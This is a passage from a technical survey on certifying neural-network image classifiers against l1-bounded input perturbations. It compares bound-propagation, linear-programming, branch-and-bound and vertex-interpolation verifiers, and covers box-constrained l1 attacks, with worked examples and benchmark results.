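CROWN's radii were 19% and 26% larger than Fast-Lin's but took about twice as long to compute, at 3.5 and 22 seconds per image. Each radius is for one randomly chosen rival class, so a radius that holds against all nine would be smaller. On a smaller MNIST network, CROWN certified an average l1 radius of 3.00 with ReLUs, 2.94 with sigmoid activations and 2.48 with tanh.

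Choosing the line with the smallest area does not always give the best bound. Take the margin |t| + 0.1 with t = x1 + x2 − 0.5, on the l1 ball of radius 0.9 around (0, 0). The margin is never below 0.1. Here |t| is relu(t) + relu(−t), and t runs from −1.4 to 0.4. CROWN's rule gives the first ReLU a slope of 0 and the second a slope of 1, so the lower function is −t + 0.1 and the bound is −0.3. Fast-Lin uses slopes of 2/9 and 7/9 and gets a better bound of −0.12. Any two equal slopes make t cancel and give 0.1, which is exact. Interval propagation also gives 0.1, since it bounds each ReLU below by zero.

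A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a user can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound. Each adjustment requires another round of bound propagation.

### The triangle and its dual

The lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 and the upper line form a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU on the range from l to u. A verifier can keep the whole triangle instead of choosing one lower line in advance. It then minimises the margin over all inputs in the ball and all ReLU outputs in their triangles. For an l1 ball, this is a linear program.

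Wong and Kolter derived the same bounds through the dual of this linear program. The dual is a maximisation problem in which every permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound, so it does not have to be solved fully. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* points out that one particular choice makes Wong and Kolter's procedure for bounding each layer identical to Fast-Lin's. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that another choice gives CROWN. The free variables of the dual are the slopes of the lower lines, so if the ranges of the ReLU inputs stay fixed, the best possible slopes reach the optimum of the linear program.

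On very small MNIST networks, with 20 ReLUs per hidden layer, the 2018 experiments solved a linear program for every neuron. This raised the average certified l1 radius from Fast-Lin's 3.93 to 4.68 with one hidden layer, and from 2.86 to 3.57 with two. The best attacks needed average l1 changes of 11.5 and 10.7, so most of the gap between certified radii and attacks remained. At 1,024 ReLUs per layer, solving a linear program for every neuron was infeasible. A faster version took 48 seconds per image on a network with one hidden layer, against 0.14 seconds for Fast-Lin.

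### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues prove that if a verifier relaxes each neuron separately, using only the range of that neuron's input, its bound can be no better than that of the linear program with triangles and the tightest ranges such relaxations can supply. Taking the dual does not improve the bound, because under mild conditions the dual of this program and the dual of the original problem with exact ReLUs both have the same optimum as the program itself. The proof allows any convex set of inputs, so it covers l1 balls.

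In the example network, the barrier is the linear bound itself. Only the upper line matters there, so CROWN, optimised slopes and the linear program all give 0.4 at radius 0.6. The linear program reaches its minimum at (0.4, 0). At that point z2 is −1 and the rival's ReLU is off, but the triangle still permits it an output of 0.1, and four times 0.1 is the whole gap to the true minimum of 0.8. (A relaxation that also uses the shape of the ball can exclude this, since (0.4, 0) is a vertex.)

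To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the tightest linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. All of these experiments used l-infinity balls. One MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and ordinary training, gave these results at radius 0.03:

| Method | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Attack finds an error | 20.4% |
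| Mixed-integer program, one-hour limit, cannot rule out an error | 48.7% |
| Tightest linear program cannot rule out an error | 65.7% |
| Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound cannot rule out an error | 75.9% |

So even the best relaxation of this kind left a wide gap. The gap was much smaller for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound as part of the loss. For one such network, at radius 0.1, the exact error rate was 14.5%, the linear program gave 17.2% and the fast bound gave 18.3%. Training can make a network easy to certify even with a loose method, which is also why interval propagation remains useful.

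The theorem does not cover methods that bound the gradient, such as Fast-Lip. On the MNIST network with one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs, Fast-Lip's average l1 radius was 4.86, slightly larger than the full linear program's 4.68, but this advantage also disappeared with a second hidden layer.

### Split the undecided ReLUs

Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into two cases, one for the inputs where an undecided ReLU is on and one for those where it is off. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no triangle. The verifier bounds the margin in both cases, discards any case with a positive bound, and splits the others again.

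The single split that settled the example at radius 0.7 also gives the exact minimum of 0.8 at radius 0.6. At radius 0.9, the bounds are 0.2 with the rival's ReLU off and −0.3 with it on. The network's actual margin at (1, 0.9) is −0.3, so the verifier returns that point as a counterexample.

Splitting can make a bound worse if the calculation ignores the condition that defines the case. The margin |t| + 0.1 equals t + 0.1 in the case where t is at least 0. But the vertex formula minimises t + 0.1 over the whole ball, where t falls to −1.4, so it gives −1.3. β-CROWN fixes this by subtracting βt from the lower function, with β at least 0. This never raises the function where t is at least 0, so the bound stays valid for that case. With β = 1, the two terms in t cancel and the bound is 0.1. The subtracted term is linear in the input, so the vertex formula still applies, and a program can adjust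 β by gradient ascent along with the slopes.

Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program in each case. *Beta-CROWN* reports running nearly a thousand times faster than these, mainly because bound propagation runs well on graphics processors. The method is complete for networks with only piecewise linear activations. MathWorks, which offers it in MATLAB, warns that it needs significantly more memory and running time.

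| Method | Bound at radius 0.6 | Bound at radius 0.9 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.0 | −3.0 | About two runs of the network |
| Fast-Lin, CROWN, fast dual bound | 0.4 | −1.4 | A backward pass for every layer |
| Optimised slopes | 0.4 | −1.4 | Many repetitions of CROWN |
| Triangle linear program | 0.4 | −1.4 | Up to two linear programs per neuron |
| Branch and bound | 0.8 | −0.3 | Can double with every undecided ReLU |

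The 2026 verification competition gives an idea of how much the later steps add on larger problems. One entrant, SuperSimple, ran only an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples, where SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because three of the image benchmarks leave out cases that plain CROWN can prove.

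Branch and bound still runs out of time on some networks, including ones trained to be easy to certify. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of the runs did not finish, and the share was 14% on the hardest of the six networks.

### Using current verifiers on l1 balls

Switching bound propagation from l-infinity to l1 only requires replacing a sum of absolute coefficients with a maximum. CROWN's formula covers every lp norm with p at least 1. The norm is a setting in auto_LiRPA, the open-source library behind α,β-CROWN, and the library's introductory example sets it to l-infinity. Anyone who changes it to l1 can test the result on the example network, where CROWN should return 0.4 at radius 0.6.

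Other tools, such as the bound propagator Luna (LeCates and Wu, 2026), accept only boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. The competitions have given developers little reason to support anything else. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses an l1 ball, though their report does not yet describe a few of them. Most specify boxes, often l-infinity balls around an image. The closest to an l1 problem is a benchmark on a large image classifier, in which some properties allow only one randomly chosen pixel to change. Proving such a property for every pixel would cover the lines from the centre to the vertices, but not the rest of the l1 ball.

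The file format is another obstacle. Competition problems use VNN-LIB, a language for stating properties of networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The grammar in the new version, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), has addition, multiplication and comparisons, but no absolute values or norms. An l1 ball written directly in terms of the inputs therefore takes one inequality for every combination of signs, which is four for the example network and 2 to the power 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

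A linear layer in front of the network avoids this. The layer takes 2d non-negative weights, one for each vertex of the ball, and turns them into an image. The specification then needs only the 2d limits and one inequality requiring the weights to add up to at most 1. However, the verified file is no longer the one in use, which Roy and colleagues criticise in similar workarounds. The verifier also has to use the inequality when it computes bounds. If it keeps only each weight's range of 0 to 1, the set becomes the l-infinity ball of the same radius.

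For images, the l-infinity ball that contains the l1 ball is usually far too large. On CIFAR-10, an l1 radius of 12 would require an l-infinity ball that lets every pixel take any value from 0 to 1, so no useful classifier could be certified. One can instead certify a small l-infinity ball and use the l1 ball of the same radius inside it, but this l1 radius is much smaller than the one a direct l1 bound can certify. On Zhang and colleagues' MNIST network with three hidden layers, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.010 for l-infinity and 1.88 for l1, about 190 times as much. On the CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers, the l1 radius was about 650 times the l-infinity radius.

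## Use the ball's vertices to tighten the relaxation

At radius 0.6, the triangle relaxation gives a bound below the true minimum because it allows the rival's ReLU a positive output at (0.4, 0), where the actual output is zero. That point is a vertex of the ball, so a verifier can compute the ReLU's output there. Singh and colleagues, whose paper is often cited as Behl et al., build a relaxation from the outputs at all the vertices. This relaxation uses more than the range of each ReLU's input, so the barrier that Salman and colleagues proved doesn't apply to it.

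### One coordinate for each vertex

As before, each point of the l1 ball is a weighted average of the centre and the vertices, with weight pk on the vertex that raises coordinate k and weight qk on the vertex that lowers it. These weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1 over all coordinates. Coordinate k of the input is its value at the centre plus ε(pk − qk).

The permitted weights form a simplex, a shape with one more vertex than it has dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. This simplex has 2d dimensions, and its 2d + 1 vertices correspond to the centre of the ball and the ball's 2d vertices. To make the weights the network's input, a program replaces each column of the first layer's weight matrix with two columns, ε and −ε times the original. The new biases are the first layer's values at the centre.

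For the example network at radius 0.6, the inputs to the two ReLUs become

2 + 1.2p1 − 1.2q1 + 0.6p2 − 0.6q2 and −1 + 1.2p2 − 1.2q2.

### Interpolate between the vertices

Whatever values we choose at the vertices of a simplex, exactly one linear function (with a constant term) takes those values. The main theorem of Singh and colleagues says that, for a neuron with a convex activation σ, this function is the tightest possible upper bound. Let t be the list of all 2d weights, b the neuron's input at the centre of the ball, and b + wi its input at vertex i. Then

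σ(w · t + b) ≤ σ(b) + Σ ti (σ(wi + b) − σ(b)).

The upper bound is valid because a convex function's value at a weighted average of points is at most the weighted average of its values there. No linear upper bound can be lower, because this one equals the neuron's output at every vertex. This upper bound and the neuron's own function, used as the lower bound, together describe the convex hull of the neuron's graph. The theorem covers ReLU and softplus but not tanh, which isn't convex.

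In the example at radius 0.6, the rival's ReLU outputs 0.2 at (1, 0.6) and 0 at the centre and the other three vertices. Its upper bound is therefore 0.2p2. The first ReLU is on throughout the ball, so it needs no relaxation, and the margin is at least

2 + 1.2p1 − 1.2q1 + 0.6p2 − 0.6q2 − 4 × 0.2p2 = 2 + 1.2p1 − 1.2q1 − 0.2p2 − 0.6q2.

The smallest coefficient is −1.2, so the minimum is 0.8, at (0.4, 0). At radius 0.9, the rival's ReLU reaches 0.8 at (1, 0.9), and the lower function becomes 2 + 1.8p1 − 1.8q1 − 2.3p2 − 0.9q2. Its minimum is −0.3, at (1, 0.9). Both bounds are exact because the margin is concave on these balls, so its minimum is at a vertex, where the lower function equals the margin. The triangle relaxation gives looser bounds of 0.4 and −1.4.

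Singh and colleagues also calculate how far the triangle's upper line overshoots at each vertex. Suppose the neuron's input runs from l to u, and its weights from wmin to wmax. At a vertex where the ReLU is off, the overshoot is

u(wi − wmin)/(wmax − wmin),

and where it is on, the overshoot is −l(wmax − wi)/(wmax − wmin). At (0.4, 0) the weight is 0, halfway between −1.2 and 1.2, so the overshoot is half of 0.2, or 0.1.

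The paper describes this gap as proportional to the variance of the weights, but that is only a rough guide. Over an l1 ball, the weights come in pairs of opposite sign. If they all have the same absolute value, every vertex of the ball has an extreme weight, and the triangle is exact at every vertex however large the variance. If a neuron has a few large weights and many near zero, the triangle is loose at most vertices, where it overshoots by about half of u or half of |l|.

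### Why a box needs so many more inequalities

A box in d dimensions has 2^d vertices, but a linear function has only d coefficients and a constant, so it can't match the neuron's output at all of them. The tightest upper bound over a box is the minimum of many linear functions. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) derive all of these functions for a ReLU in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. If all d of the neuron's weights are nonzero and the ReLU is active in some parts of the box and inactive in others, there are at least d such functions and at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ items from d. That maximum is 1,260 for d = 10 and about 10^237 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

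The proof cuts the box into simplices and interpolates on each one. With the extra coordinates, an l1 ball is already a single simplex, so each neuron needs only one upper inequality, and the size of the relaxation grows linearly with the network. Without them, the ball has 2d vertices in d coordinates, which is usually too many for one linear function to interpolate. In the example, no linear function of x1 and x2 equals 0.2 at (1, 0.6) and 0 at the other three vertices.

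The box version is still usable in practice. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the most violated inequality in linear time, so a solver can add inequalities as needed.

### Carry the simplex through the hidden layers

To use the theorem in the next layer, a program needs a simplex that contains the first layer's outputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so an upper bound on their sum gives such a simplex. The sum is convex in the layer's input, so the program can find its maximum, α, by checking the vertices. It then divides the layer's outputs by α and multiplies the next layer's weights by α. This leaves the network's function unchanged, and the rescaled outputs add up to at most 1.

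In the example at radius 0.6, the two hidden outputs sum to 2 at the centre and to 3.2, 0.8, 2.8 and 1.4 at the vertices, so α is 3.2. Before rescaling, the new simplex has corners at (0, 0), (3.2, 0) and (0, 3.2), which makes it much too large, because the second ReLU never outputs more than 0.2.

Suppose a second hidden layer contained the neuron relu(h − 0.1), where h is the output of the rival's ReLU. Interpolating over the new simplex gives an upper bound of about 0.97h. The triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound of 0.5h, based on h lying between 0 and 0.2. In the first layer, interpolation is never worse than the triangle, but in later layers either can be tighter. Singh and colleagues therefore keep both upper bounds for every neuron.

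### Solve the relaxation with backward passes

The relaxed problem is a linear program, but general-purpose solvers are too slow for networks of realistic size. To allow bound propagation instead, Singh and colleagues replace the two upper bounds on each neuron with their weighted average, and the two lower bounds with a single line whose slope is between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, Simplex Verify, then works backwards from the margin as CROWN does.

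At the input, this leaves a linear function of the 2d vertex weights. Its minimum is the constant term plus the smallest coefficient, or just the constant term if no coefficient is negative. For fixed averages and slopes, this solves the simplified problem exactly and takes about twice as much computation as a CROWN pass.

Gradient ascent then improves the averages and slopes, as in α-CROWN. In the example at radius 0.6, giving the interpolated bound weight s and the triangle bound weight 1 − s yields a lower bound of 0.4 + 0.4s on the margin, so gradient ascent raises s to 1.

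### Where the bound stops being exact

Even with one hidden layer, the relaxation can be loose if some switching ReLUs raise the margin and others lower it. Suppose the correct class's score in the example gains the term 4 relu(2x2 − 1), computed by a separate neuron. This term cancels the rival's score, so the true minimum at radius 0.9 becomes 0.2. But the relaxation gives −0.08 because it bounds the two neurons separately and allows them different outputs for the same input.

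With more layers, even a perfect relaxation of each layer may not be enough. Take the l1 ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), with hidden outputs h1 = relu(2x1) and h2 = relu(−2x1), and let the next layer compute the margin

|h1 − 1| + |h2 − 1| − 0.5.

For every input, at least one of h1 and h2 is zero, so the margin is at least 0.5. The vertices (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give hidden outputs of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both also contains their average, (1, 1), where the margin would be −0.5. No input produces (1, 1), but a verifier that relaxes one layer at a time cannot rule it out.

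*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses a similar example on a square. It also proves that, for any input polytope (including any l1 ball) and any number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above the best lower bound that layer-by-layer relaxation can give. Relaxing a fixed number of consecutive layers together doesn't remove this problem. Splitting the input set into suitable convex pieces makes the bound exact.

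*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) also starts from the vertices of the input set. Layer by layer, it constructs a finite set of points whose convex hull also over-approximates the set of possible outputs.

### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Singh and colleagues tested the method on one MNIST network and six CIFAR-10 networks, all convolutional. The CIFAR-10 networks had between 3,172 and 49,402 ReLUs. One was trained normally, and the others were trained on adversarial examples from SLIDE, an l1 attack that changes a few pixels at a time. The training radius was 0.3, except for the largest network, where it was 0.05. None of the networks was trained to be easy to certify.

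The tests covered all 10,000 MNIST test images and 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images. The main baseline was the same bound-propagation solver with only the triangle's upper bound. The baseline took six steps of gradient ascent and Simplex Verify took three, to equalise their running times. Each needed 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per image on a graphics processor. Another comparison used the commercial solver Gurobi to solve both relaxations fully.

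The table gives the percentage of images verified, along with accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on what any verifier could achieve.

| Network | Radius | Under attack | Triangle, propagation | Simplex Verify | Triangle, Gurobi | Vertices, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Wide | 0.35 | 98.2 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 45.2 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 0.5 | 73.5 | 33.6 | 48.0 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
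| CIFAR-10 Wide | 0.5 | 77.0 | 17.9 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 0.5 | 69.8 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide, ordinary training | 0.5 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 22.4 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10 Medium | 0.5 | 80.5 | 48.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 Big | 0.2 | 82.3 | 60.0 | 66.4 | – | – |

The gain over the baseline is 13.6 percentage points on MNIST and between 2.6 and 14.4 points on CIFAR-10. Simplex Verify came within 1.3 points of Gurobi's result on the same relaxation. Gurobi took 23 to 72 seconds per image on four processor threads. On the two largest networks, it exceeded the five-minute limit.

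The gain was smallest on the Deep network, which has the most layers. This would be expected if the simplices get looser from layer to layer, but a single network is weak evidence. All the methods used the same ranges for the hidden neurons' inputs, which came from 20 steps of the triangle baseline, so the comparison measures only the new bound's effect on the final calculation. Using the new bound for the hidden ranges as well might increase the gain.

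In the supplement, Singh and colleagues compare Simplex Verify with Active Set, a solver that uses the many-inequality relaxation for boxes. On the first five networks in the table, Active Set verified 43.0%, 45.5%, 26.8%, 10.9% and 20.9% of images, only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points less than Simplex Verify. Box methods can therefore achieve most of the improvement over the triangle relaxation. The advantage of the simplex is speed, since Active Set took 4.5 to 7 seconds per image, about 100 times as long as Simplex Verify.

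More than half of the MNIST images remained undecided, since 98.2% survived the attack but only 44.6% were verified. The CIFAR-10 radii are also far below the usual 12. A radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by about 128 of 255 brightness steps.

Simplices also occur outside l1 balls. For example, a text classifier that averages the embeddings of its words takes as input a weighted average of the vocabulary's embeddings. Singh and colleagues tested a classifier that identifies ten kinds of food from a photograph and a recipe, and let the attacker replace the recipe with any text from a 1,000-word vocabulary. On two adversarially trained networks, verified accuracy rose from 17.9% to 42.2% and from 8.0% to 32.8%, with the same running time. On a third network, accuracy under attack was only 19.2%, and both methods verified about 1%.

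### The cost of enclosing a ball in a box

CROWN and its variants use the l1 norm to compute the range of each ReLU's input. They then bound each ReLU between two lines that must hold over that whole range, regardless of the other ReLUs' inputs. In effect, the lines are valid on a box, which includes combinations of inputs that the ball excludes.

A sum of ReLUs shows how loose the box relaxation can be. Let the rival's score be relu(x1) + … + relu(xd), on a ball of radius 1 around zero. Since relu(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the only nonlinear part is half the sum of the absolute values. The usual upper line, (x + 1)/2, replaces each |xk| with 1, which bounds the nonlinear part by d/2. Its true maximum is 1/2 over the l1 ball and √d/2 over the l2 ball, so the box overestimates this maximum by a factor of d for l1 and √d for l2.

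*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the l2 case by keeping the slopes from α-CROWN and recalculating the constant term so that the bound only has to hold on the l2 ball. It derives the new constant from a semidefinite relaxation, which accounts for how the inputs share the ball's radius. Solving such a relaxation directly takes time cubic in the network's size, but here it reduces to a formula with one extra parameter per layer. For a single layer of ReLUs on a ball around zero, the paper proves that the new constant is the best possible for the given slopes. For the sum above, the constant is √d/2 instead of d/2.

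The largest network tested was a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons, checked on 200 images at an l2 radius of 8/255. α-CROWN verified 2.5% of the images, and methods with branch and bound verified at most 6%. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants together verified 47.5%. SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%, close to the upper limit of 72.5% set by attacks. However, the networks had been retrained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours both SDP-CROWN and the Lipschitz method. On a small MNIST network, methods with branch and bound verified 36% to 41% of the images, more than SDP-CROWN's 32.5%.

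Without such retraining, SDP-CROWN becomes much looser. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the axes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape and also optimises the slopes. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at an l2 radius of 32/255, this raised verified accuracy from 9% to 39.5%. Branch and bound raised it further to 49%, and attacks showed that it could not exceed 63.5%.

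### Later methods for l1 balls

An appendix to the affine-image paper extends the method to every lp norm with p at least 1. For p below 2, the semidefinite step uses the same constraint as for l2, so the constant term for an l1 ball is no better than for the l2 ball of the same radius. The l1 norm helps only with the ranges and the final minimisation.

For the sum of ReLUs with d = 3,072, the true maximum over the l1 ball is 1. Interpolation at the vertices gives this value exactly, while the affine-image method gives an upper bound of about 28 and α-CROWN gives about 1,537. This example favours interpolation because the network has only one layer and the ball is centred on the kinks of all the ReLUs. In deeper layers, the tilted ellipsoids may describe the hidden outputs better than the rescaled simplices do. Chiu and colleagues' experiments focus on l2, so it is unclear which method would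 verify more images on l1 balls.

Other recent work treats the l1 ball mainly as a secondary case. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) defines a network as robust only if it withstands l1, l2 and l-infinity changes, but its training losses cover only l2 and l-infinity.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of l0 Attacks*, study attacks that may change a few pixels by any amount, and cite the simplex method as a verifier for l1 balls. One of their volume formulas implies that a d-dimensional l1 ball fills only 1/d! of the smallest box around it, which is less than 10^-1900 for an MNIST image. But volume is a poor guide to how tight a bound will be. The convex hull of their few-pixel attacks is a stretched l1 ball without the points whose pixel values fall outside the permitted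 range. The hull and the stretched ball have almost the same volume, yet bounds computed on the hull are much tighter.

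## Account for the allowed range of the inputs

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but the l1 ball can contain points outside this range. If a pixel has the value 0.9, the vertex that raises it by 0.5 is not a permitted image. The vertex formula still gives a valid lower bound, because the minimum over the permitted images in the ball can't be below the minimum over the whole ball. But the bound can be too pessimistic. If darkening a black pixel would do the most damage, the formula overestimates the damage an attacker can do at every radius, because that pixel can't get any darker.

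The overestimate can be large at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12, because no colour value can change by more than 1. If one coefficient has absolute value a and the rest are zero, the vertex formula gives a fall of 12a, but the true fall is at most a.

### Spend the radius on one coordinate after another

The room rk of coordinate k is the distance it can move in the direction that lowers h before it reaches 0 or 1. If ck is positive, the attacker lowers xk, so rk = xk. If ck is negative, the attacker raises xk, so rk = 1 − xk. To minimize h over the part of the ball inside the box, the attacker takes the coordinates in decreasing order of |ck| and moves each by its whole room until the radius runs out, moving the last one by whatever radius is left.

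With coefficients (−3, 2, 1), input (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and radius 0.5, the vertex formula gives a fall in h of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, at the point (1.4, 0.5, 0.2), whose first coordinate exceeds the limit of 1. The greedy rule raises the first coordinate by only 0.1, which lowers h by 0.3. It then uses the remaining 0.4 to reduce the second coordinate, which lowers h by another 0.8. The largest possible fall is 1.1, at (1, 0.1, 0.2). If h is 1.3 at the centre, its true minimum is 0.2, while the vertex formula gives −0.2. Using the pixel limits without the radius is no better here, because moving all three coordinates to their limits also gives a fall of 0.3 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.5.

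To prove that the greedy rule is optimal, let ak be the distance that coordinate k moves in the harmful direction. Movement in the other direction only raises h, so the fall is at most Σ |ck|ak. Each ak is between 0 and rk, and together they add up to at most ε. For any number λ ≥ 0,

Σ |ck|ak = λ Σ ak + Σ (|ck| − λ)ak ≤ λε + Σ max(|ck| − λ, 0) · rk.

No permitted change can lower h by more than the right-hand side, whichever λ we choose. We set λ = |cs|, where s is the coordinate where the greedy rule uses up the radius. The rule moves every coordinate before s by its whole room, and moves s by ε minus the sum of those rooms. This lowers h by the sum of |ck|rk over the earlier coordinates plus |cs| times the radius left for s, which rearranges to exactly the right-hand side, so no other change can lower h more. In the example, λ = 2 gives 2 × 0.5 + (3 − 2) × 0.1 = 1.1. If the radius exceeds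 the total room, every coordinate reaches its limit and setting λ = 0 completes the proof.

Both looser bounds are special cases of the inequality. Setting λ to the largest absolute coefficient gives the vertex formula, and setting it to 0 gives the bound from the pixel limits alone.

Croce and Hein derive the same rule in *Mind the box* for an attacker who wants to raise a loss. Their statement of the result has a misprint that sorts the coefficients from smallest to largest, but their proof uses the correct order. The misprinted order would give a fall of only 0.8 in the example, and a verifier that used it could certify a network that is not robust.

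The rule requires little more computation than a sort, so a bound-propagation program can use it wherever it would otherwise use the vertex formula, including when it computes the ranges of the ReLU inputs. As before, the result is a certificate only if the linear function lies below the margin on the whole set.

Methods that need a list of vertices are harder to adapt. For an all-black CIFAR-10 image and radius 12, every image with up to 12 colour values set to 1 is a vertex of the cut ball. The cut ball therefore has more than 10^33 vertices, compared with 6,144 for the full ball. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that Simplex Verify, which they attribute to Behl and colleagues, does not currently support an l1 ball cut by a box.

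### Attacks that waste part of the radius

After each step, a PGD attack projects its result onto the permitted set, which means moving it to the nearest point in that set. SLIDE and another early l1 attack did this in two stages, first projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. This always produces a permitted image, but the clipping leaves part of the radius unused.

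Suppose a step in the example proposes the change (0.6, −0.5, 0). Projecting it onto the l1 ball of radius 0.5 shrinks both nonzero entries by 0.3, giving (0.3, −0.2, 0), and clipping then cuts the first entry to 0.1. The result, (0.1, −0.2, 0), uses only 0.3 of the 0.5 radius and lowers h by 0.7. Projecting directly onto the intersection of the ball and the box gives (0.1, −0.4, 0), which uses the whole radius and lowers h by 1.1, the largest possible decrease. Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger l1 norm than the exact projection, and usually gives a smaller one. The exact projection takes O(d log d) time, the same as an ordinary projection onto the l1 ball.

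The box also affects how many coordinates an attack should change at once. Without it, the best attack on a linear function changes a single coordinate. With it, Croce and Hein calculate that the best attack changes about 25 coordinates on average for an image with random pixel values and a radius of 12. This is roughly twice the radius, because a pixel can move by 1/2 on average before it reaches the edge of the box. Their attack, l1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of all coordinates in each step and reduces the number as it finds sparser adversarial examples. The stronger version first searches balls of three times and twice the radius, then projects what it finds onto the target set.

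Croce and Hein compared l1-APGD with five other gradient-based attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 networks at radius 12, giving most attacks 100 iterations. l1-APGD left the lowest accuracy on 11 of the networks. One network was 48.8% accurate under SLIDE but only 37.1% accurate under l1-APGD. The exception was a network with masked gradients, which was 41.4% accurate under l1-APGD but only 20.2% accurate under an attack that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein therefore included a gradient-free attack in l1-AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks for testing defences. l1-AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one published defence from a reported 59.6% to 7.6%.

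A weak attack can also ruin adversarial training. When Croce and Hein trained a network on examples from ten-step SLIDE, it stayed robust to SLIDE, but its accuracy under l1-APGD suddenly dropped to nearly zero. Training with ten-step l1-APGD avoided this and gave 59.7% accuracy against the worst of several attacks, 7.9 points more than the next best network. They suspect that SLIDE's examples are all similarly sparse, so the network never learns to resist examples with different sparsity, but they did not test this.

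Later comparisons have mostly confirmed that l1-APGD is strong, though not always efficient. In *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, it scored slightly better than PDPGD under l1 on ImageNet but took three times as long. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) adapted it to search for the smallest adversarial change instead of searching at a fixed radius, and kept the exact projection. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, their combination of attacks matched or beat l1-AutoAttack on all 13 held-out networks. The gains were at most about two percentage points on a score that measures how close an attack comes to the best results of all the attacks they ran.

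### Limit the change to each pixel as well

An attacker may also limit the change to each coordinate, to avoid conspicuous changes to single pixels. The greedy rule still applies if we replace each coordinate's room with the smaller of its room and this limit. With a limit of 0.2 in the example, the three coordinates move by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the largest fall shrinks from 1.1 to 0.9.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested such limits on ordinary image classifiers, with l1 radii of 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some limit of 32/255 or less. Most attacks succeeded on about 90% of images or more without the limit, so they could lose some strength without failing much more often. Results were less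 consistent on adversarially trained networks. On two networks trained against l-infinity attacks, l1-APGD kept less than 95% of its original success rate under every limit tested.

Clipping lowered the success rate even more here than in the earlier attacks. With a limit of 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 network, l1-APGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when it stayed within the limit throughout the search, but on only 46.7% when Shirian and colleagues ran it without the limit and clipped the result. For another attack, the success rate fell from 91.9% to 3.8%.

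One of their results also shows how much an attack can miss. On an ImageNet network, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a limit and on 78.75% with a limit of 32/255. Any change allowed under the limit is also allowed without it, so the unlimited search must have missed many adversarial examples.

### Change a few pixels by any amount

A few-pixel attack may set t pixels to any values between 0 and 1 but must leave the rest unchanged. Researchers call this an l0 attack because the "l0 norm" of a vector v counts its nonzero entries. The set of permitted images is not convex, since the average of two images that each change a different set of t pixels can change more than t pixels.

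For a linear function of a greyscale image, the most that pixel k can contribute to the fall is |ck|rk, the absolute value of its coefficient times its room. The largest fall is the sum of the t largest contributions. In the example, the contributions are 0.3, 1.0 and 0.2. The first pixel has the largest coefficient but only the second-largest contribution, because it has little room. In a colour image, the attacker can change all three channels of a chosen pixel, so its contribution is the sum over the channels.

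A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so this bound is also exact for the hull. Each pixel's change can be written as a fraction of the most it could change in that direction. Changing a pixel from 0.9 to 0.95 is half of the possible increase, and changing it from 0.9 to 0.45 is half of the possible decrease, so both count as 1/2. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the hull consists of every image in the box whose fractions add up to at most t. Without the box, this condition describes a stretched l1 ball.

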